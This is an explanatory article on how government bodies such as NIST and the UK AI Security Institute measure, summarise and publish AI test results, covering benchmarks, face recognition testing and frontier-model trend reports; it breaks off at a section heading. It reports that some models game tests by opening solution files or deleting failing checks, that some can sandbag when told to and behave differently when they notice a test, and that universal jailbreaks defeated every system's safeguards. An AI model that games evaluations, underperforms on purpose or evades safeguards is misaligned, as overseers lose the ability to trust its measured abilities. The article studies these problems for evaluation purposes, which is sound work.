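# How public bodies collect, summarise and filter measurements of AI systems

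## How an AI test result reaches a public body

Government agencies and intergovernmental organisations test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, gather results from other testers, check them and publish summaries. Much of this work now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, and AI agents, which use a language model to operate software over many steps. Officials use the results to judge how people could misuse a new system, whether to buy it, and how fast the technology is advancing. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That figure came from a government institute's tests.

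Most AI test results begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The non-profit Aspen Digital, in *Benchmarks 101* (2025), compares benchmarks to standardised school tests. A typical benchmark pairs prompts with expected answers. Each question or task is called an item, and a metric is a number that an evaluator computes from the answers, such as the share of items solved. The well-known benchmark MATH consists of problems from past high-school mathematics competitions.

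### The main public bodies

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, writes voluntary standards and guidelines, such as the draft guidance on automated testing that it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. A small centre within NIST tests leading models. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its published evaluations carry that name or an older one. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a September 2026 executive order that requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre had no statute of its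 own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, which took over AI policy when the government scrapped its technology ministry in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI is a research body, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that it "is not a regulator".

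The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, regulates AI. Under the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, advises it but has no regulatory powers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, collects statistics and recommends policies to its member countries, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

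Government institutes also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its guide for evaluators, *Best Practice*, covers many of the choices in the example that follows.

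### From a test item to a published chart

Suppose a university group wants to measure how well AI models repair faults in computer networks. The group writes 200 items, each describing a broken network, and a program marks every proposed repair right or wrong. The benchmark, the model and the scores in this example are invented.

Of the 200 items, 120 are routine and 80 are difficult. On any one attempt, the model has a 90 per cent chance of solving a routine item and a 40 per cent chance of solving a difficult one. Its expected score is 0.9 × 120 + 0.4 × 80 = 140 items, or 70 per cent. With 80 routine items and 120 difficult ones, the same model's expected score would be 60 per cent.

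The group also has to ask whether its items measure network repair at all. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Many leading AI models for dermatology score highly on a standard collection of skin images. But Aspen Digital recounts that when researchers tested popular models on a benchmark that separates results by skin tone, performance fell significantly on darker skin. The high scores did not reliably show how well the models would detect cancer across all patients. A test can also contain errors. Researchers found that about 30 per cent of the biology and chemistry items in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, had wrong or unsupportable answers, so a model can lose points for answering correctly.

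Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. Suppose 20 of the difficult network items, with their solutions, were on a public forum whose pages the developer used for training. The model can now recall all 20 solutions, but without them it would have solved only about eight of the items. Its score rises from 70 to 76 per cent, although it is no better at repairing unfamiliar networks.

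A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. If the best models two years later solve 196, 197 and 198 of the 200 items, two or three errors in the answer key could account for the whole gap between them. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading systems.

Next the evaluator chooses a prompt, the text that presents each item to the model. If the prompt doesn't state the format the grading program requires for the repair, the program might reject 12 correct answers, and the score drops from 70 to 64 per cent. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before they answer. If high effort raises the chance of solving a difficult item from 40 to 55 per cent, the score becomes 76 per cent. The evaluator can also add a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. A model that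 can try a command and read the error message might solve 70 per cent of the difficult items, which brings the score to 82 per cent.

These choices of prompts, tools and settings make up elicitation. Too little of it leads evaluators to underestimate a model. Evaluators can also overestimate a model by repeatedly adjusting the prompt on the same items that supply the final score, because the prompt ends up tailored to those items. The Network counts this tuning on scored items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Two evaluators testing the same model can also measure systems of different ability if they use different providers, because some providers store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text it can take in at once.

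When the model attempts each item several times, the grader must also choose a rule for scoring the attempts. The table shows four such rules applied to five attempts per item, assuming the attempts are independent.

| When an item counts as solved | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one attempt succeeds ("pass@5") | 97% |
| At least three attempts succeed | 72% |
| Each item earns the share of attempts that succeed | 70% |
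| All five attempts succeed | 36% |

The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, where *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt. This is about 92 per cent for a difficult item (1 − 0.6⁵) and almost 100 per cent for a routine one. An agency worried about attackers, who can keep trying until something works, has reason to look at the top row, while a hospital that needs every repair to work should look at the bottom row.

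Chance affects the percentage as well. If the 200 items are a sample of all the faults the group could have written, the standard error of a 70 per cent score from single attempts is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 64 to 76 per cent, so another model that scores 73 per cent may be no better.

The developer has announced a score of 82 per cent, obtained with high effort and a scaffold. A public body runs the same test with a plain prompt and gets 70 per cent, or 140 of the 200 items. Its staff then read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, and find that on eight of those items the model opened a solution file left in the test environment. This is a form of gaming, which means raising a score without raising the ability it stands for. The Network gives other examples, such as models that search for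 benchmark answers online or delete the checks that their code fails. A developer can also game a test, for instance by training a model on puzzles written to resemble the test's items. The public body still has to decide how to correct its score. Counting the eight items as failures gives 132 out of 200, or 66 per cent, while dropping them from the test gives 132 out of 192, or about 69 per cent.

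The body settles on 66 per cent for network repair and combines this with the model's 90 per cent on a test of general knowledge. A rival model has 76 per cent on network repair and 78 per cent on general knowledge. With equal weights, the first model leads by 78 to 77. If the body gives network repair three times the weight, the rival leads by 76.5 to 72. Hand-picked weights can be replaced by statistical methods such as item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of models from the same answers. Someone must still choose which benchmarks to include.

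The last step is drawing the chart. On an axis that starts at zero, bars of 78 and 77 look the same. If the designer starts the axis at 75, the first bar is 50% taller than the second.

### Goodhart's observation

Developers and their customers and investors also read the chart. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People usually quote a later, more general version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the example, a high score was at first a fair sign of skill, since a model had few other ways to get one. Once the score brings in sales, the developer gains from anything that raises it, and giving the model practice on similar puzzles may cost less than building a better model.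 Aspen Digital compares this to teachers who "teach to the test".

A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. Aspen Digital also says that a benchmark for protein structure prediction inspired AlphaFold, an AI system that greatly improved such predictions. The contest behind that benchmark uses structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot memorise the answers and can gain little except by predicting better. How far Goodhart's observation applies to a given score depends on how easily someone can raise the score without improving what it measures, and on who stands to benefit.

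### Four sources of measurements

A public body has the most control over tests it runs itself, because it picks the items and settings and can keep the items secret. In July 2026 NIST launched an AI Technology Evaluation that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Such tests require staff and money, and testing a model before it goes on sale also requires the developer's cooperation.

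Self-reported results are scores that developers publish for their own systems. These results appear early, and developers know best how to get good performance out of their models, but they also have the most to gain from a high score. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the British institute, made this objection in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

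Third-party evaluators, such as the British firm Apollo Research, test systems they did not build. Their independence is limited when the developer chooses and pays them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) overstates this problem when it argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors of their choice, since government institutes also test models.

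Academic benchmarks, many of which are open to anyone, come from researchers who often have no product to sell. The researchers supply the questions, but someone else usually runs the test. A developer's score on a university's benchmark is therefore still self-reported, and the developer has the same freedom to choose prompts and scaffolds that allowed the invented model's score to rise from 70 to 82 per cent.

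### What makes a source trustworthy

An evaluator first needs access to the model. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star. This access depends on goodwill because AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They cite a Politico report that the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

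Independence from government matters as well as independence from companies, because people in either could gain from a particular result. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the US administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). According to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

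Outsiders can judge such fears better when an evaluator discloses its method. The Network advises evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the model version, the provider and every setting. Readers need those details to see that 82 and 70 per cent are scores for two set-ups of one model, not conflicting results. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Readers now have one less way to check the centre's work, at a time when doubts about its independence have grown.

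Disclosure also lets others repeat a test. A second run should give nearly the same score, though rarely an identical one. Models vary in their answers even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests. Evaluators can run each item several times and report the spread. It is harder for outsiders to repeat a held-out test, because the evaluator keeps its items from developers and the public so that the answers stay out of training data. This secrecy also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes like those in Humanity's Last Exam.

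## Public testing before 2022 and the proposal that governments monitor AI

NIST tested commercial AI systems on held-out data for years before governments founded institutes to test language models. One of these tests is the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which scores software that recognises people in photographs. In 2017 NIST turned it from a periodic test into a continuous one, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

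### How NIST tests face recognition software

A face recognition program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the program declares a match when the score reaches it. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A program's accuracy therefore can't be expressed as a single percentage, as Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who administers the test, explained to Route Fifty.

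NIST compares programs by setting each one's threshold so that all have the same false positive rate, and then comparing their false negative rates, as Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* describes. Suppose two programs each wrongly match 10 out of a million pairs of strangers. If one misses 50 of 10,000 genuine pairs and the other misses 200, their false negative rates are 0.5 and 2 per cent, and the first program is better at that false positive rate.

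Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST publishes all results with the organisation's name, and a developer can withdraw without a public record only until NIST has received the software. A company therefore can't hide a poor score, whereas it can when it tests its own system. The developer fits the software to a standard interface, runs it on validation images and sends it to NIST in encrypted form. NIST runs the software on the same images on its own computers to confirm that the outputs are identical. It then times the software, runs the full test on photographs that developers do not see, and publishes a report.

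NIST has other rules that make gaming harder. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, state that a program may not adapt to the test images or contact any server. If NIST catches a program trying to do either, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Developers may submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data. Even when the test images are secret, each score reveals a little about them. A developer who could submit every day might try hundreds of small changes and keep those that happened to suit NIST's photographs, but three scores a year are too few to do this.

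These rules are less useful to someone buying the software, because an entry does not have to be on sale. A vendor can submit a prototype that differs from its product.

### The 2019 study of demographic effects

In December 2019 NIST published a study of whether the error rates of face recognition algorithms differ by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American police mugshots and pictures from applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race. They included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where the proxy is reasonable.

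False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. Women had two to five times the false positive rate of men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than the middle-aged.

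False negative rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and the differences depended on the algorithm and the photographs. In the mugshots, black people had the lowest false negative rates. In the border photographs, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others.

To see what a hundredfold difference can mean in practice, suppose a program wrongly matches one in 10 million pairs of strangers from country A and one in 100,000 from country B. An agency searches for a person in a database of 10,000 other people from the same country. If the search amounts to 10,000 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, where *p* is the false positive rate for a single comparison. That is about 0.1 per cent for someone from country A and 9.5 per cent for someone from country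 B. Some search algorithms work differently, and Grother and colleagues found several with no detectable demographic differences in false positives.

Most academic studies had missed such differences because they reported false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate. Most operators use one fixed threshold for everybody, so Grother and colleagues measured both kinds of error for each group at the same threshold.

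They also refused to average results across algorithms, saying this would be like averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A user normally runs one algorithm, and overall false negative rates ranged from below 0.5 per cent to above 10 per cent. SIA (2020), the security industry's trade association, was less reluctant to generalise and took the study as confirmation that face recognition works "far more effectively" across demographic groups than widely reported. NIST also generalised in its own news release, saying that most algorithms showed demographic differences. Both statements are compatible with the data, since the best algorithms did much better than the rest, but a buyer can't learn from either how a particular product performs.

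### Gender Shades

Much of the debate about bias in face recognition had started with a smaller audit of a different technology. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of two existing benchmarks, so they built a more balanced set of faces and compared error rates for each combination of gender and skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. An overall score can hide a gap this large. If darker-skinned women made up 5 per cent of a test, an error rate of 34.7 per cent among them would add less than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

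Grother and colleagues objected that people had used this result as evidence against face recognition, which the audit did not test. A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a category, while a recognition program compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. This objection about construct validity is sound. But NIST's study then found demographic differences in recognition software too, so the suspicion the audit had raised was justified for many algorithms.

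### The programme since 2019

NIST had been giving developers figures on demographic differences since 2017, hoping they would reduce those differences. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that developers in NIST's tests had a stronger incentive to lower their overall false negative rate. NIST planned to report results in a way that would encourage developers to equalise false positive rates across groups.

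This raised the problem of how to summarise the differences. In a draft from July 2022, NIST examined three measures that other researchers had suggested, added two more and found none of them perfectly suited, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Part of the difficulty is that the ratio between two groups' error rates can be large even when both rates are very low. One program might have false negative rates of 0.1 and 0.4 per cent for two groups, and another might have rates of 4 and 5 per cent. The higher rate is four times the lower in the first program and 1.25 times in the second, so the second is fairer by this ratio, although both groups would have fewer false negatives with the first.

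NIST's preferred candidate divided the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of the rates for all groups. (For two groups, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their rates.) A result of 1 means all groups have the same error rate. The two invented programs score 2 and 1.1, so the program that makes more mistakes for everyone still gets the better score. The measure's advantage over the ratio of worst to best is that one group's unusually low rate affects it less.

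In the published results, vendors' scores on this measure were almost all between 1 and 2 for false negatives, but ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false positives. The vendor Corsight AI announced that its false positive rates were equal for men and women in the black and white test groups, but its rate for the worst-affected demographic group was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both can be true because NIST's measure covers more groups than the announcement did.

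NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, now shows several measures side by side, with separate comparisons by region, sex and age. Readers can choose the comparison that matters for their use, but vendors can also advertise the one that makes them look best.

In 2023 NIST split the vendor test into two programmes, as Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers recognising people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other tasks, such as estimating age. Both run continuously. In July 2026 NIST extended testing on hidden data to other kinds of AI.

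Some of the face tests have become too easy. The vendor ROC (2024) described certain FRTE benchmarks as saturated and called for making them harder by measuring false negatives at lower false positive rates. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that demographic disparities persisted in September 2026. The following month, NIST began requiring new entrants to its database-search test to first reach a minimum accuracy at comparing pairs of photographs, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

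### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments track the whole field of AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that technologies such as face recognition and deepfakes kept surprising governments even though researchers had worked on them in public for years. Governments manage the economy with regular inflation figures, but for AI they relied on occasional meetings of experts.

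The proposal defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system performs a task, and monitoring as repeating measurements over time so that officials notice changes. Whittlestone and Clark classed both Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 study as periodic audits, and wanted a continuous stream of such results. One reason is that developers keep updating their systems, so a system that met a standard last year may no longer meet it. Comparing trends can also show an imbalance. If AI for attacking computer systems improved much faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into defence.

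Under the proposal, governments would track AI systems already in use, including their biases, their reliability in new conditions, the harm they cause and the industries that adopt them. Governments would also follow research through publications, benchmark results and the computing power, data, money and talent that go into it. These inputs can give earlier warning than test scores. Researchers had found, for example, that language models improve predictably with the computing power used to train them.

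Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and control the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets, search tools and indexes, though universities and companies could do part of the work. They argued that analysts who work alongside policymakers are more likely to measure what those policymakers need. The government also builds expertise and can reuse the data for new questions without depending on a contractor. They added that indexes run by think tanks or companies can be short-lived and lack government-level access to national data.

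Governments could combine several sources into composite measures. The proposal's example is ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, together with harder variants of it. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that were difficult for AI systems of the time, and ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as cartoons and sculptures. If the best system's accuracy rose in a year from 80 to 90 per cent on ImageNet but only from 40 to 42 per cent on a variant, the gap would grow from 40 to 48 percentage points. This would be a sign that systems were improving on familiar pictures but not much on unfamiliar ones. A simple average of the two scores would rise from 60 to 66 per cent and would not show the widening gap.

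Whittlestone and Clark also described how their plan could fail. A government might pay for a "measurement body" that has weak links to the rest of government and produces figures that no decision depends on. They recommended starting with small pilot projects that each meet a department's existing need. They suggested, for example, tracking where companies deploy AI for economically important tasks, for officials who want to know how jobs may change.

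### Measures that still had to be built

The case for the proposal depends largely on the idea that the AI field already produces useful data and that governments only need to bring it together. Whittlestone and Clark did note that robotics is hard to evaluate because physical conditions vary and experiments are expensive, and they wanted governments to fund new measures where none existed. But they expected composite measures to be relatively easy to make.

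NIST's experience with face recognition suggests that test results can be hard to summarise even in favourable conditions. The right answer to each comparison is clear, the government owns millions of suitable photographs, and NIST had years of practice, yet it could not find one fully satisfactory summary of how error rates differ between groups. Broad abilities are harder to measure because evaluators must first agree on what counts as success. Benchmarks still often fail to capture important capabilities, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI.

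In a later handbook chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) put more weight on producing new measurements. He recommended broadly increasing measurement and assessment work, and then coordinating it with what regulators and others demand. This is harder than collecting existing results, since someone has to pay for the new tests and keep them up to date.

### Rankings and gaming

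Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to publish rankings of AI systems, for example by fairness or energy use, like the American Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Rankings would inform buyers and give companies a reason to compete. There was some evidence that publicity works, since IBM updated its software to reduce bias after the Gender Shades study.

The proposal includes little about companies that might improve their rank without improving their product. Goodhart's observation applies directly, because the rankings are meant to turn a measure into a target. The proposal also relies on existing datasets and well-known public benchmarks, which developers can study and train on. NIST had been guarding against this since at least 2019 by using hidden photographs and limiting submissions. That remedy was therefore available, but it requires a government to run tests itself.

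Even without gaming, a ranking depends on the tester's choices. *NIST age estimation results* (Singal, 2026) reports that in NIST's tests of software that estimates age, the order of the algorithms changes with the weight given to each age group, the demographic mix, the image resolution and the age threshold. A shop that must refuse alcohol to teenagers could reasonably choose a different algorithm from a website that wants to estimate the average age of its visitors, but a government that publishes a single ranking makes that choice for both.

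### Access to companies

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so governments would examine what was commercially available and learn no more than an ordinary customer could. They made a partial exception for national security, where companies might share confidential information about emerging threats. The limit makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, and Clark's own company was among those that would benefit.

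Testing systems as an ordinary customer also weakens the early warning that the proposal promises, because a customer can test a system only once it is on sale. Before then, officials would have to rely on published papers, including to estimate how much computing power a developer had used, and a company can stop publishing such details. In NIST's vendor test, developers could already submit prototypes that no customer could buy, and governments later obtained privileged access to some unreleased language models. *The Closing Window* calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, arguing that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

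### The three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments did not adopt their proposal. Companies would take advantage of the lack of measurement to deploy AI that harms others, and governments would have no tools to respond. Governments would fall further behind companies in their knowledge of AI, and surprises would lead to hurried and imprecise laws. Finally, private funders would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

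Later events are an imperfect test of these predictions because governments adopted only part of the proposal when they set up institutes to test AI models. Supporters can attribute any success to the parts governments adopted and any failure to the parts left out. The predictions also have no deadline more specific than "the coming years".

The third prediction was partly correct. Developers pay some of the organisations that evaluate their models, but public institutes also test models, so commercial schemes did not fill the gap alone.

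The evidence is mixed on whether the gap in knowledge between governments and AI companies has grown or shrunk since 2021. Governments have learned more in that time. The British institute can now measure how fast AI systems improve at cyber tasks, but it still depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

The first prediction is causal, so confirming it would require cases of harm that better measurement would have prevented. Face recognition offers only limited support. NIST published detailed error rates for named vendors in 2019, and Biometric Update reported that bias had decreased by NIST's 2022 results. Governments had the measurements, but four years later the disparities remained.

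## Government institutes test frontier models and publish trends, 2023 to 2025

Whittlestone and Clark had expected governments to examine AI systems as ordinary customers do. The British government went further in November 2023 by founding AISI to test the most advanced systems, often called frontier models, with help from the companies that build them. By February 2024 the institute had hired 23 researchers in about four months and had begun testing models before their release, according to the progress reports on its website.

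The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share findings, access and staff. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to the reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. In June 2025 the US government announced plans to turn the American institute into CAISI, as NIST (2025) told its advisers. The centre, since renamed, still works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists these among its tasks, along with unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

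Developers give AISI access voluntarily too. Some governments now impose legal reporting duties on developers, but AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. A developer typically lets AISI send prompts to one version of a model, known as a checkpoint, through an online interface. AISI sometimes gets this access before the public does, or gets a version with different safeguards. It often can't fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

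For two years, most results went to officials and the models' developers. AISI explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that progress had become so fast that the public needed the data too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the government wanted to counter hype and misinformation, build trust and give the public "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI.

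### How AISI combined its tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI used six kinds of evaluation, but it did not use every kind in every field or publish results from every kind.

| Kind of evaluation | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Automatically graded task sets | Give the model questions or short hacking puzzles |
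| Long-form tasks | Ask for a long piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol |
| Agent tasks | Let the model act in a simulated environment, such as a computer network |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists try to defeat the model's safeguards |
| Human uplift studies | Compare people who have the model's help with people who don't |
| Human-impact studies | Measure effects on users, such as emotional dependence |

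To make a typical chart, AISI ran each task ten times per model, recorded the share of successes, and averaged these shares over all the tasks in a set. It then drew a line through the best average achieved up to each date, so the line rises when a new model beats every earlier one and otherwise stays flat.

Repeating each task matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high by chance. If ten equally capable models each had a 50 per cent chance of solving any of 50 tasks, the highest of their ten scores would average about 61 per cent with one attempt per task. A line showing the best score so far would then suggest progress even though the models were equally capable. With ten attempts per task, the highest score would average about 53 per cent.

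Repeating the tasks does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, which AISI estimates separately. Its standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and *n* is the number of tasks. If a model always solves 15 of 25 tasks and never solves the other ten, its average is 60 per cent, *s* is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.5/√25, or 10 percentage points. A hundred repeats would leave it at 10, because the uncertainty comes from which 25 tasks the testers wrote. The formula also treats the tasks as independent. If five of them depend on the same trick, a model will tend to pass or fail all five, and the real uncertainty is larger.

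AISI compared models with human experts in chemistry and biology. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best model's biology score was 60 per cent higher than the experts'. Its score was therefore about 61 per cent (38 × 1.6), and it still lost more than a third of the marks. A score of 61 per cent in chemistry would be only 27 per cent higher than the experts', so these relative figures depend on who sat the test. AISI counted four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent experience, and a panel of only laboratory biologists might have scored differently.

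### Headline results

AISI found rapid improvement in every field it tested. In late 2023 models solved less than 9 per cent of its "apprentice-level" cyber tasks, and two years later the best models solved 50 per cent. In 2025, for the first time, a model completed an expert-level task, which typically requires at least ten years of experience. These levels are rough, as AISI describes an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience in the summary but one to three years in the glossary.

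The best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour. By mid-2025 the average success rate was 42 per cent, according to AISI.

AISI also tested safeguards, the measures that developers use to stop models from helping with harmful requests. It found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats safeguards across a range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours to get them from another model released six months later. This fortyfold difference compares only two systems, so it does not measure the industry's rate of progress. AISI reported that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent models, and that safeguards were often weaker outside biology.

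AISI also tested whether models help people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The corresponding increase in probability is smaller. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 54 per cent, or 2.7 times that of the internet group.

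### What a best-so-far line leaves out

An evaluator who plots only the best score to date leaves out a lot of information. In an invented example, six models come out in one year, and an institute gives them all the same tasks.

| Quarter | Scores of new models | Best so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | A 30%, B 12% | 30% |
| Second | C 28% | 30% |
| Third | D 45%, E 20% | 45% |
| Fourth | F 44% | 45% |

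Four of the six models score 30 per cent or less, but the last column shows only that AI reached 45 per cent in the third quarter. These lower scores matter to a hospital or ministry that uses one of those four models, though less to a security agency worried about the most capable model an attacker could use.

The choice of tasks also affects the line. Suppose half of the tasks are short and half are long. Model A solves 55 per cent of the short tasks and 5 per cent of the long ones, while model D solves 80 per cent of the short tasks and 10 per cent of the long ones. The line would rise by 25 points if the test used only the short tasks, and by 5 points if it used only the long ones.

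Elicitation can change which model appears to make the breakthrough. If the testers added ten points to D's score by spending two weeks improving its scaffold, D would have scored 35 per cent with the same treatment as the others. The line would then run 30, 30, 35, 44, and most of the year's progress would come from model F in the fourth quarter.

AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold also needed only about 13 per cent as much text processing as the original to reach a 25 per cent success rate. On SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software repairs, the best scaffolds from outside developers improved the average success rate by almost 40 per cent in late 2024.

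AISI published these comparisons alongside its trend lines, so a careful reader can recover part of the missing information. One chart shows each unnamed model's results on the first three of nine stages in a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into step by step. Models increasingly passed the easiest stage, but success rates on the other two remained low.

The chart dates introduce a smaller distortion. AISI plotted each model at its original release date, even when it had tested a later checkpoint. This can place a higher score too early and make progress look slower than it was.

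### Scores below a model's ceiling

In an appendix, AISI warns that it may be underestimating the most that models can do, especially in the hands of attackers. This is because AISI often can't fine-tune the models, gives them less computing power than they could use while answering, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the particular task. An attacker with time and money might do all three of these things. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the government goes too far when it promises, in its factsheet, an authoritative picture of what these systems "can and cannot currently do".

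A model could also lower its own score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. AISI also said that its monitor might miss some forms of sandbagging.

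A score can also overstate what a model would do outside the test, even if it understates what the model could do on the test. AISI's tasks are simplified, and a model that solves them may fail in a real laboratory or network, where cost and delays matter. In a real network, defenders also respond to attacks.

### Task length and the faster estimate of 2026

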